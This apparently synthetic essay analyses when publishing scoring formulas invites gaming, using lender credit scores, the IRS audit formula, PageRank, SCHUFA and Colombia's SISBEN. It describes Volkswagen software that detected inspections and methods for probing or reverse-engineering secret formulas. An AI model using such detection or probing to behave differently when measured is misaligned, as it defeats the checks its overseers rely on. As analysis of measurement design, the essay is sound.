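# Secret scoring formulas and measurements that still work when everyone knows the method

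## When knowing the formula makes it possible to cheat

Banks, tax agencies, welfare offices, search engines and schools use scoring formulas, which turn observable facts about someone into a number. They use the number to help decide who gets a loan, an audit, a benefit or a place. People who know how a formula works can sometimes improve their score without becoming more deserving, and organisations often give this as their reason for keeping formulas secret. How good a reason this is depends on what goes into the formula and how much of it people know.

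Suppose a lender scores loan applicants partly on how many credit cards they hold. The lender wants to know how likely each applicant is to repay, which is the target, but nobody can observe this on the day of the decision. The number of cards is a proxy, which the lender can observe and which was correlated with repayment in its past records. The applicant is the measured party, who gets the score and has a stake in it (elsewhere this may be a firm or an AI system). If applicants learn that extra cards raise the score, some will open more. As Ghalme, Nair and colleagues point out in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), opening more cards has nothing to do with an applicant's true chance of repaying.

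*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a similar trick in ordinary credit scoring, where people open new card accounts to lower their credit utilisation, the share of their available credit they are using. Someone who owes $2,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using half of it. Opening a second card with the same limit lowers the figure to a quarter, even though the person still owes $2,000.

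Gaming means changing a proxy to raise the score without a matching change in the target. It need not be dishonest, since the borrower with two cards has told no lies and broken no rules. But the lender's records came from people who opened cards because they wanted them, and once people open cards to raise their scores, the link between cards and repayment weakens. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) roughly states the law as saying that once a measure becomes the public's goal, it stops being a good measure. The paper gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, but if admissions officers counted books, parents could buy an attic full and leave them unread.

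### Four things a measurer can keep secret

At least four things about a score can be secret: the formula, the input data about the party being measured, the items or cases drawn for a given measurement, and the fact that a measurement is taking place. People who argue about secret scores often treat these as one secret, but publishing one need not reveal the others.

A lender could publish its whole formula without revealing any applicant's file. An exam board can publish the syllabus and marking scheme months ahead while keeping the questions secret. Drivers may know the legal alcohol limit and how a breath test works without knowing where the police will be on a given night. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known.

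That last piece of knowledge can be very useful by itself. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) mention drivers, drunk or sober, who take a longer route on New Year's Eve to avoid checkpoints, and Volkswagen models whose software reported false emissions during inspections. Volkswagen needed some way to distinguish inspections from ordinary driving so that the cars could behave differently in each.

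In Colombia, by contrast, households know the questions but not how their answers are scored. The government uses a survey called the SISBEN to score poor households from 0 to 100, and the score determines whether they qualify for a range of benefits. Lopez (2020), in *Experimenting with Poverty*, a study for the Colombian foundation Karisma, reports that the national planning department refused in 2019 to explain the algorithm, arguing in part that disclosure could lead people to alter the recorded information.

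In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) distinguish between a formula's features, the weights on them, and the outcome it predicts. Their running example is a parole score. The authorities want to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime if released, but their data are about arrests, so the formula predicts rearrest for any offence. Knowing this doesn't help a prisoner cheat, but it lets the public ask, among other things, whether rearrest is the right thing to predict.

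### The conditions for gaming

Cofone and Strandburg's article is mainly an attempt to say when disclosure does damage. Their argument comes down to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The disclosure is specific enough to act on.
- The measured party can change the proxy.
- The change costs less than it gains.
- The change does not also improve the target.

They also require that the proxy be only loosely tied to the target, but this mostly follows from the other conditions, because a proxy that someone can easily change without changing the target is already loosely tied to it.

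Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected applicant will change their features only if they can reach an accepted profile at a cost of less than 2. Cofone and Strandburg add that someone with partial information must discount the gain by the chance that the plan fails. If a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and the necessary changes cost $200, the changes are worth making with a 50% chance of success but not with a 10% chance. Vague disclosure therefore protects a formula even when every feature in it is easy to change. Having many interacting features also protects a formula, because the applicant has to make all the coordinated changes, not just the least expensive one.

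The two legal articles nearly contradict each other on how specific a disclosure can be before it enables gaming. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosure of the four leading factors that lowered a person's credit score. Bambauer and Zarsky say people can clearly use this to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg think a list of features without weights gives a would-be gamer little to work with, and note that banks and credit bureaus already publish such lists. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because some disclosures reveal more than others. Applicants can't tell from "number of cards" on a bare list whether a fourth card would help or hurt, but they can if a notice says they have too few. When the change is easy to make, knowing which direction helps may be enough to game the score.

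Suppose, then, that the lender has published everything, weights included. Four proxies that it might use come out very differently:

| Proxy | Can the applicant change it? | Is the change worth the cost? | Does repayment become likelier? | Open to gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |
| Postcode | Yes, by moving house | Seldom, for one loan | Probably not | Seldom |
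| Number of cards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debts repaid on time | Yes | Often | Disputed | Disputed |

An applicant can lie about their age or give a cousin's address. Bambauer and Zarsky call this altered input, and distinguish it from altered conduct, where the record is true but the person behaved that way only to influence the score. Their other two kinds of gaming are avoidance, as at the checkpoints, and obfuscation, where people flood the system with misleading signals. Cofone and Strandburg consider altered input a minor threat in most settings, because a lender can check documents or get the data from someone other than the applicant.

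Lenders can make a formula harder to game by relying on things like age and postcode. Bambauer and Zarsky list this as a standard countermove and explain its drawbacks. The law may forbid the use of age. A formula that relies on postcode shifts its errors onto people in poorer neighbourhoods, who can do no more about it than people trying to game the formula can.

### Gaming and real improvement

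Repaid debts are the hard row of the table to classify, because the two articles treat nearly the same behaviour in opposite ways. For Cofone and Strandburg, a person who learns that prompt payment raises the score and starts paying on time to get a loan has probably become a better borrower, even though the motive is strategic. Bambauer and Zarsky describe prospective home buyers who start using credit cards and dutifully pay them off. In their view, this produces the history that creditors look for without making the buyers more responsible debtors.

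The articles disagree about facts more than definitions, since both count a change as gaming only if the target stays the same. A lender could investigate by comparing the default rates of people who began paying promptly after the rule became public with those of people who had always done so. The kind of change would also matter. Clearing an overdue debt leaves a borrower owing less, while putting groceries on a card and paying the bill each month shows rather little about whether someone can carry a mortgage.

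Whether a change counts as gaming also depends on what the score is meant to predict. Some employers check job applicants' credit records, though Cofone and Strandburg note that there is little evidence that credit status predicts how productive an employee will be. Paying bills on time may make someone a better borrower but not a better bookkeeper, so the same change in a credit record can be improvement for the bank and gaming for the employer.

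Publishing a proxy can do good when it is closely tied to what it is meant to measure. Students who get the syllabus in advance study what is on it and learn more, as the examiners wanted, whereas students who get the questions in advance can memorise the answers and skip the rest. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a software company that picks recruits by their subscriptions to computer magazines, which anyone can take out. If the company switched to grades in software engineering courses and said so, applicants would have a reason to earn good grades, and most of them would have to learn some software engineering to do so.

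Cheating can improve a decision. Suppose a prisoner hides a drug addiction from the parole formula, which then predicts rearrest less accurately. If violence was what the authorities cared about, and this prisoner was never likely to be violent, the lie has led to the right decision. Cofone and Strandburg consider this correcting an error rather than harmful gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky similarly accept that a job applicant clever enough to exploit a loophole may really be more talented than the competition, but they expect such cases to be rare.

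### A formula that got out

The Colombian score has not always been secret, and its early history is a clear case of a gamed formula. In the 1990s, an urban family with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines survey records of some 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Municipal officials got the scoring algorithm some time after July 1997, and a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at 47.

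Poverty does not bunch up on one side of a line like that, and household surveys with no benefits attached showed a smooth distribution over the same period. Camacho and Conover also searched for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of those families, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In most cases, the score on file matched the one the algorithm gives for the recorded answers, so most of the manipulation must have involved false answers rather than an altered total.

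All four conditions held. Officials had the exact weights, they processed the interviews themselves, they could easily change an answer, and doing so made nobody poorer. They stood to gain votes, and the break was larger where mayoral elections were closer. The case also shows a limit to the reassurance Cofone and Strandburg find in third-party data, because in Colombia it was the third party that had the motive to cheat.

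Around the same time, people were also learning that a family needed a low score to qualify, while many had believed that having an interview was enough. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of knowing the weights from the effect of knowing the cutoff. Politics also played a part before 1997, while the formula was still secret. Many local politicians were already holding more interviews around election time, and the algorithm let them be more precise. The planning department's later response went beyond secrecy. Lopez describes a plan to check the survey answers against at least 34 public and private databases.

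### How often secrecy is justified

Bambauer and Zarsky think that everybody games the systems that judge them. Teenagers take crash courses for college admission tests, and drug couriers clear the fast-food wrappers out of their cars. They think gaming usually leads to more error. They consider less transparency a reasonable response, along with richer data, more complex models and frequent changes of formula, but they doubt that any of these can restore the accuracy of a world without gaming. They don't give a general rule for when to allow secrecy. Besides accuracy, they want to weigh people's control over how others judge them, the fairness of who wins and loses, and the effort that both sides waste on gaming and countering it.

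Cofone and Strandburg are much more suspicious of secrecy. They call the threat of gaming "overstated" as a blanket argument against disclosure, and point out that organisations have their own motives for exaggerating it. Secrecy can hide bias, or a formula that never worked well. An organisation that relies on a weak proxy does face gaming, and can use this as an excuse for not finding a better proxy. They think the organisation should have to show that a particular disclosure meets the conditions, and that even then the benefits of openness might outweigh some gaming.

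Neither article counts how many real formulas could withstand publication, so how common they are remains an open question. In practice, the articles differ on who bears the burden of proof. Cofone and Strandburg's procedure is better here because it considers each feature separately. The lender might have grounds for hiding the weight on credit cards but not the weight on age. The procedure's weakness is that it relies on withholding weights. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a formula may leak, and that outsiders can often learn the formula from its decisions.

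A measurer whose formula can be gamed has two broad ways to respond. One is to hide the formula and count on those being measured not to work it out, as tax agencies, search engines and credit bureaus have done. The other is to design a measurement that stays accurate even when they know the whole method. This can work because only a random draw is hidden, because the formula already accounts for the effort and expense of faking, or because the procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning that telling the truth is the best choice for those being measured.

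## Secret formulas in tax audits, web search and credit scoring

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only a small share of tax returns, and for more than fifty years it has used a secret formula to help choose which ones. The formula, called the Discriminant Function (DIF), scores each return on how likely an audit is to change the tax substantially. It uses the figures on the return as proxies for the target, which is tax that someone owes but hasn't reported.

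The IRS has good reason to fear that taxpayers would game its formula, because they write most of the figures on a return themselves, and a false figure takes no more effort to write than a true one. IRS computers compare the return with records of wages and interest sent in by employers and banks, but nobody sends a record of what customers paid a plumber in cash.

### How the IRS builds its audit score

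IRS staff have described the general method openly, but the real numbers are secret. *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, a paper by Hiniker from the 1980s, goes through the method step by step with made-up numbers.

The data come from research audits, in which the IRS examines a random sample of taxpayers in depth and records both what they reported and what the auditor found. Ordinary audits would be a poor source because the IRS picks those returns for looking suspicious, so they reveal little about the others. In Hiniker's time, the IRS did research audits every three years. The successor to these audits, the National Research Program, selected 13,449 individual returns in 2013 out of some 145 million, according to *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

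The IRS then divides the returns into classes, mainly by income and by whether the taxpayer has a farm or another business. Each class has its own formula because a farmer's return looks very different from a salaried employee's. Scores from different classes are therefore not comparable.

Within a class, the statisticians compare returns on which the audit raised the tax a lot with returns on which it changed the tax little or not at all. They originally left out returns on which the tax went down, because these had no distinctive pattern. Hiniker says that this became politically unacceptable to administrators, who wanted the IRS to care as much about overpayment as underpayment. The IRS began counting large changes in either direction, although it expected to lose some accuracy.

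The next step is to look at how the two groups filled in each line of the return. These are some of Hiniker's invented figures for one line:

| Amount reported | Share of returns needing an audit | Share of other returns | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
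| $451 and over | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

An amount between $201 and $225 is 2.5 times as common among returns that need an audit as among those that don't, so it gets a ratio of 2.5. Each ratio is multiplied by a weight for its line to give points. In this example the weight is 2, so the amount gets 5 points. Because some lines are correlated, the weights keep the formula from counting the same warning sign twice. The statisticians then drop the lines that contribute least, usually leaving 10 to 15, and add up the points from the remaining lines to get the return's score.

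A taxpayer with a leaked copy of the table could take three points off the score by reporting $226 instead of $225. Knowing only that the IRS looks at this line would help much less, because the points don't rise or fall steadily with the amount.

The IRS doesn't need to rank accurately the returns it will never audit, but there are so many of them that they dominate the fitting. Its statisticians so discarded the returns with low scores, roughly the bottom half, and refitted the formula to the rest. Hiniker reports that this improved the ranking among the highest scores by 10–15%. In an early trial, the IRS used DIF and each of its older methods to select a tenth of the same 13,000 returns, then audited every return selected. DIF was the best at finding large changes in tax.

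A high score doesn't automatically lead to an audit. Experienced examiners go through the returns from the highest score down, discard those with a good explanation, and decide what to ask about on the others. The score doesn't help them decide what to ask, because it doesn't show why a return scored high. According to GAO, about 1,553,000 individual returns scored above the threshold in 2013, examiners reviewed about 152,000 of them, and about 77,000 were audited.

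### The law that protects the formula

Section 6103(b)(2) of title 26 of the U.S. Code (2021) lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns to audit, and the data it uses to set them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" the assessment or collection of tax or the enforcement of tax law.

Congress added this provision in 1981 with Susan and Philip Long's cases specifically in mind, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Long v. IRS* (1984). The Longs had been using the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the data from the random audits, not the formula. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1979 that the IRS must release the data as long as this didn't risk identifying taxpayers. In 1984, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the new provision applied to the Longs, but held that judges must examine the claim of serious harm themselves instead of taking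 the IRS's word for it.

When a lower court did examine the issue, the IRS won. The Longs had offered three ways of editing the data to protect the formula, including releasing only a small part of each sample. In *Long v. IRS* (1987), the Ninth Circuit let stand a finding that even partial data "could easily allow educated insight" into the formulas. The judges also thought so much editing would amount to creating new records, which the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require.

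Judge Canby dissented in part. The Longs' first proposal was to release only the corrected figures for each return, without the figures the taxpayer had reported or the change in tax. Canby wrote that nobody could reconstruct the formula from the corrected figures. This is hard to dispute, because DIF links what people report to how much their tax changes, and the corrected figures alone contain neither. Those figures would still have told researchers something about American taxpayers' incomes and deductions.

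The IRS also withholds the scores themselves. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces an email from the agency's Chief Counsel's office about a request for a DIF score in a legal dispute. The lawyer advised that a score falls within the protected "standards", and quoted the statute only as far as the word "examination", which leaves out the condition about serious harm. One score would reveal little about a formula with about a dozen inputs. The case for withholding scores is stronger if many taxpayers can ask for them, since someone who collected enough scores and returns could start to work out the points the formula assigns.

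### How well the secret score works

Keeping a formula secret is only useful if the formula is good. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, tested the IRS's DIF formula in *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019). It took 3,430 returns that the IRS had received in 2015, selected using DIF, and finished auditing between October 2016 and June 2017. It split the returns in each of 11 classes into four ranges by score and calculated the average extra tax in each range. In 7 of the 11 classes, the highest-scoring range didn't have the highest average.

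This apparently damning result comes from small samples. The classes had between 25 and 814 returns, and a few large cases could swing an average. In one class the second-lowest range averaged $115,267 a return, while the two ranges above it averaged about $17,000. In the class with 25 returns, the top range had a negative average, meaning the audits there reduced people's tax overall.

The test was also harsh, because the top range failed even if it lost narrowly. In one of the seven classes where it failed, it averaged $10,510 and the range below it averaged $11,344. If scores had no connection with the results, each of the four ranges would come first in about a quarter of the 11 classes, or roughly three. The top range came first in four. It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether the score was useful among the returns that the IRS audited.

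The IRS objected that the period was too short, that four ranges were too few, and that TIGTA had left out audits by less senior examiners. TIGTA reran the test with about 41,000 returns and 20 ranges per class. The top range did not rank first in nine classes, or in seven after an adjustment to limit the effect of extreme results. TIGTA said this confirmed its finding.

The rerun makes DIF look better. With 20 ranges, a useless score would put the top range first in only one class out of 20, so two classes out of 11 is more than expected by chance, and four is a lot more. The averages in the largest classes are more informative. In the largest, with 9,771 returns, the average rose from $3,921 in the lowest range to $11,151 in the highest. In another large class it rose from $3,421 to $7,200, but TIGTA counted this as a failure because one range lower down had reached $7,426. The score seems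 to do little in some other classes. In one with 1,343 returns, the lowest range had the highest average.

Both tests are also limited because they cover only returns that the IRS had chosen to audit. According to the IRS, these come from the top 2–3% of scores, and examiners had already removed many that didn't look promising. A score could be very good at separating this group from the rest and still be poor at ranking the returns within it. TIGTA acknowledged that its results might not hold for high-scoring returns in general.

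The IRS rejected the recommendation to look into the results. It said that the random audits supported its formulas, and that it had updated 10 of the 11 since those returns came in. TIGTA replied that the IRS was checking the formulas against the same source of data it had used to build them. This criticism is fair if the IRS used the same returns for both. Checking the formulas against a random sample that the statisticians hadn't used to build them would be a proper test, and a better one than TIGTA's, but outsiders can't run it.

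Another way to judge the score is to compare it with random selection. TIGTA reports the share of audits by revenue agents, the IRS's more senior examiners, that ended with no change to the return. In the 2016 fiscal year, this was 12% for returns selected by DIF and 13% for the random research audits. Two years earlier, it was 14% for DIF and 11% for the random audits, so the secret formula did slightly worse than random selection that year.

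The two rates aren't cleanly comparable, though. A research audit goes through nearly the whole return line by line, while an ordinary audit concentrates on a few issues, so the research audit is more likely to find some small mistake. The research sample is also stratified, meaning that the IRS deliberately takes more returns from some groups than from others. And a $50 correction counts as a change just as a $50,000 one does, although DIF is meant to find the large ones. In 2016 the research audits brought in only $6,882 per return, compared with $33,771 for a category that combines DIF with some miscellaneous audits. Part of that gap may come from a different mix of taxpayers, but DIF is probably better than chance.

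### Newer models for choosing audits

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS still used DIF to rank individual returns but had given part of the examiners' job to a machine-learning model. The model predicts what each line of a return should contain, given the other lines, and compares this with what the taxpayer wrote. It passes the three most suspicious issues to the auditor, who can ignore them. The IRS says this freed 14 examiners to do audits. It estimates that those audits could bring in about $26 million more a year.

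The IRS had also tested a model for selecting returns to audit. In a pilot, the audits it selected produced more tax per hour of work than those chosen by existing methods, but more of them found nothing wrong. Managers hadn't decided whether to use it. The decision is partly a value judgment about whether catching bigger evaders justifies auditing more honest people.

These models learn from the returns themselves and don't need past audits, so they are quick to update when people change how they file. But they flag unusual returns, which can be correct. They could also miss a deduction that nearly everyone in some trade exaggerates, because the exaggerated figure would look normal. Random audits can catch this because the auditor checks the figure against receipts.

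TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its new models, once in use, did better than the old methods. The IRS agreed to set one up, subject to staffing. Long passages of the published report are blacked out, including most details of how the models work, so readers have to rely on TIGTA for this judgement.

### What outsiders could not check

People had long suspected that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more than others, but nobody outside the agency could show it. The IRS doesn't record race, tax returns are private, and the selection methods are confidential. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, this changed after President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2021 to assess their effects on racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team and gave it access to anonymised records.

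*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The estimated gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was about half a percent.

Elzayn and colleagues give a range because they had to estimate race from people's names and neighbourhoods. They calculated each taxpayer's probability of being Black and used it in two ways. The first method counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which mixes the two groups and makes the gap in audit rates look too small. The second measures how steeply audit rates rise with the probability. This tends to make the gap look too large, because even among Black taxpayers,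 people with more distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods are audited more. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers checked this reasoning on about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina, where voter records include race.

Most of the racial disparity came from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Among people claiming the credit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. DIF seems to have had little to do with the disparity. A separate program, the Dependent Database, selected about three-quarters of the credit audits, using rules and risk scores about matters such as where a child lives.

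Elzayn and colleagues then simulated different ways of selecting people for audit. They used nearly 72,000 random research audits from 2010 to 2014, because ordinary audits don't show what the IRS would have found on the returns it didn't audit. A simulated formula picked Black claimants more often than others when it was designed to find overclaimed credits, as the Dependent Database was, but less often when it was designed to find the most unreported tax of any kind.

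This is because people with business income owed the largest sums, having hidden so much of that income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black. A formula based only on credits gives them low priority, because much of what they owe is ordinary income tax. Auditing them also costs more, because auditors have to go through business accounts instead of asking by post for proof that a child lives at an address.

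So the main problem was the choice of target, the part of a formula that Cofone and Strandburg think an agency can disclose without helping anyone cheat. The IRS had said publicly that the program looked for overclaimed credits, but researchers also needed the audit records to discover the effects of that target. Even the Stanford team, some of whom learned how the IRS selects returns, couldn't publish details that might help taxpayers avoid an audit. They suspected that the prediction model itself added to the disparity, but had only suggestive evidence.

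The IRS acted fairly quickly once the findings were out. In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said its own work had validated the general findings and that it had begun changing how it chose these audits. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* later quoted the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, as saying the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" their number. None of this required publishing the formula, but it did require giving independent researchers access, which they got because of a presidential order.

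### Google's move from a published formula to a secret one

Web search went in the opposite direction from what one might expect of a secretive industry, because Google's original formula was public. In 1998 its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published PageRank, which scores a web page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. For a page A, with pages T₁ to Tₙ linking to it, the formula is

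PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where C is the number of links on each page and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 4 and two links therefore adds 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.7 to each page it links to. With 40 links it would add only 0.085.

PageRank used links as a proxy for quality, on the assumption that people link to pages they find useful. Anyone who reads the formula can see what to buy: links on important pages that have few other links. In a companion paper, Page, Brin and two colleagues described buying links as the worst manipulation likely to occur, but believed it was under control because it cost money.

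But a high place in Google's results soon became valuable, and people began buying and selling links. The best-known case involved the American department store J.C. Penney, which in late 2010 was at or near the top of Google's results for searches as general as "dresses" and "bedding". The *New York Times* reported in February 2011 that thousands of links to the store had appeared on unrelated websites. J.C. Penney denied authorising them, and Google moved its pages far down the results by hand.

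Publication does not fully explain PageRank's decline, because someone who had never seen the formula could have guessed that links mattered by looking at which pages ranked well. Still, Google stopped publishing its ranking formulas as it added more signals to them. It does publish long guidelines for the people it pays to judge the quality of its results. These describe what Google considers a good page without revealing how its software identifies one.

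Part of Google's secret became widely known in 2024 through internal documentation that the company had accidentally put online. It listed about 14,000 attributes that Google's systems could store about pages, sites and links, but it didn't include the weights or make clear which attributes Google used for ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or incomplete. Without the weights, the list was of limited use to someone trying to game the results. It was more useful for checking Google's public statements, because it described data on users' clicks, which Google's representatives had for years played down as a ranking factor.

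Competitors have also tried to get the data behind the rankings. In 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government wanted Google to share a wide range of search data with its rivals, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that this would let them reverse-engineer its technology. In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its index data and some of its data on how users interact with results, but less than the government had asked for. The order didn't require Google to publish its ranking algorithm. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing.

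EU lawmakers tried to separate useful from harmful disclosure. Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150 required search engines to describe publicly the main parameters that determine ranking, and their relative importance. It did not require them to disclose algorithms, or any information that would "with reasonable certainty" enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. This test is stricter than the one in the American tax provision, under which the agency makes the first judgement about harm. It is also close to Cofone and Strandburg's view that an organisation should have to justify each thing it hides.

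### Credit scores in the United States

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, discloses about as much as Article 5 asks for. Its scores run from 300 to 850, and it publishes the approximate importance of five categories:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
| Mix of types of credit | 10% |

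The formula that turns a credit file into a score remains secret. FICO says the importance of each category varies from person to person, so the percentages it publishes are only a general guide.

People can tell from the published weights what kind of behaviour helps, but often not whether a particular trick will raise their score. For example, the borrower from the first section who opens a second card to halve their credit utilisation should do better on amounts owed. But the new account counts against them under new credit and lowers the average age of their accounts, and the weights don't show whether the gain outweighs the harm. Paying off half the debt instead would reduce utilisation by the same amount without these drawbacks.

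Payment history, the biggest category in a FICO score, is also the hardest to fake. A borrower can build a good one only by making payments, and lenders, not the borrower, report them. This is probably why FICO can be fairly open about it.

### Germany's public credit score

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, used to be more secretive than FICO. In 2014 the country's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people could find out what data SCHUFA held about them, but that the weights in its formula were a trade secret. In March 2026 SCHUFA replaced the secret formula for its main score, which drew on about 250 data points, with a public one that has twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999.

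The EU's Court of Justice had put pressure on SCHUFA. EU data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by computer and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because the bank usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

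The second ruling, in February 2025, came after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court said that the credit bureau had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, which personal data it had used and how. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the bureau believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or a court, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the bureau's interest in secrecy.

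The German government had meanwhile drafted a new section 37a for its data protection act. The draft, from February 2024, would have barred companies from basing credit scores on people's addresses (including postcodes), their names, data from social networks, or the payments in and out of their bank accounts. Companies would also have had to tell people on request which criteria had affected their scores most.

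SCHUFA's twelve criteria include missed payments, recent instalment loans, recent applications for credit, and the ages of a person's oldest bank contract and oldest credit card. Some are easier to change than others. People can't make an account age faster, although some may now keep an unneeded card to preserve its age. Clearing an overdue debt takes money. Applications are the easiest to change. Someone who plans to ask for a mortgage next year can avoid applying for other credit until then, though this probably doesn't make them a better borrower.

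The Federation of German Consumer Organisations reported in June 2026 that people felt pushed to adapt their behaviour to the new score. This is to be expected when a formula becomes public, and some of the changes may be harmless or even good. But the report relies on complaints, which come from people unhappy enough to write in, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether people are successfully gaming the new score, or on whether it predicts missed payments as well as the old one did. Worse predictions wouldn't prove gaming, because a formula with twelve criteria might be less accurate than one with 250 data points even before anyone has had time to react to it. To separate the two effects, SCHUFA could calculate both scores for the same people and compare how well they predict defaults, first for loans made just before the change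 and then for loans made a year or two after it. If the new score was nearly as accurate as the old one at first and then got worse, while the old one did not, gaming would be a likely explanation.

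## How outsiders learn a secret formula

An organisation reveals a little about its secret formula each time it uses it. A loan applicant, for example, knows roughly what is in their own file and learns whether the lender approved the loan. One such pair of input and output reveals very little, but outsiders can collect more by pooling many people's results, trying one case after another, or, when the secret is a set of test answers, repeatedly submitting guesses and checking the score.

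### Pooling results from many people

In early 2018, two German campaign groups, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, set out to reverse-engineer the then-secret formula behind SCHUFA's credit score. In a project called OpenSCHUFA, they asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them. The records included scores as precise as 97.41%, which reveal far more about a formula than yes-or-no decisions do.

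If SCHUFA's score were a weighted sum of 250 data points, anyone who could see all 250 could work out the weights from 251 sufficiently varied records. Volunteers sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests, and about 3,000 records came back to the project, but the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) had still not worked out the formula by that November. SCHUFA held at most three data points on almost a quarter of the people, and it used several versions of the same score at once. The records suggested that age, sex and frequent moves affected the score and that young men often did worse, but they didn't show how much each factor counted or whether the formula combined them.

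The volunteers weren't a random sample of Germans either. The organisers had planned to correct for this by asking people from missing groups to donate their data. But SCHUFA began giving people much less data after new EU data protection rules took effect in May 2018, so later donations were useless. An organisation can make pooling much harder by giving each person less data.

The project's most striking finding was that some people had bad scores despite having no missed payments or other black marks. The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that the scoring procedure was broken. This doesn't follow, because people who have never defaulted can still differ in how likely they are to default. A fair test would compare the scores with later repayments, which a one-off copy of someone's records doesn't include. The project did learn enough to raise the question of discrimination, but too little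 to help anyone game the score.

The statistician Amir Aczel tried something similar with the IRS's audit formula after an unpleasant audit of his own. He published the results in 1995 as *How to Beat the IRS at Its Own Game*. The book's blurb, which the bookseller Wonder Book reproduces, describes an analysis of thousands of tax returns.

Aczel had less information than OpenSCHUFA, because taxpayers don't see their scores, only whether the IRS audits them. With an audit rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 returns would include only about ten audits. The examiners also discard many high-scoring returns, so a return that wasn't audited may still have had a high score.

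According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tips on How to Keep Off the IRS' Audit List* (1996), Aczel found that the risk depended on the ratio of deductions to income:

| Part of the return | Caution above | Computer flags the return above |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised deductions | 35% | 44% |
| Business income | 52% | 63% |
| Farm income | 59% | 67% |

Some experts doubted that Aczel had cracked the formula. The three pairs of cutoffs are much simpler than the points system Hiniker described, and at best they could roughly summarise which returns tended to score high. The article doesn't report how often the cutoffs correctly predicted an audit. Wrong guesses about a formula can also do harm, and accountants warned the newspaper's readers not to give up legitimate deductions just to look safer.

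### Probing one case at a time

Outsiders need far fewer results if they can choose the inputs. Suppose a lender's website gives an instant yes or no to whatever details a visitor types in. By halving the range with each attempt, a visitor can find an income cutoff between $0 and $100,000 to within $100 in ten attempts. Real loan applications are less convenient for this, because a string of recent applications can lower a credit score.

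In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) applied this reasoning to airport security. In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration had introduced a system that used secret profiles to select passengers for closer inspection. Passengers can tell when they are inspected more closely, so a hostile group could learn which of its members the profile overlooked without learning what was in it. Random searches don't have this weakness, because the outcome of one trip doesn't help predict the next. Using statistical analysis and computer simulation, Chakrabarti and Strauss concluded that the profiling system was less secure than random searches.

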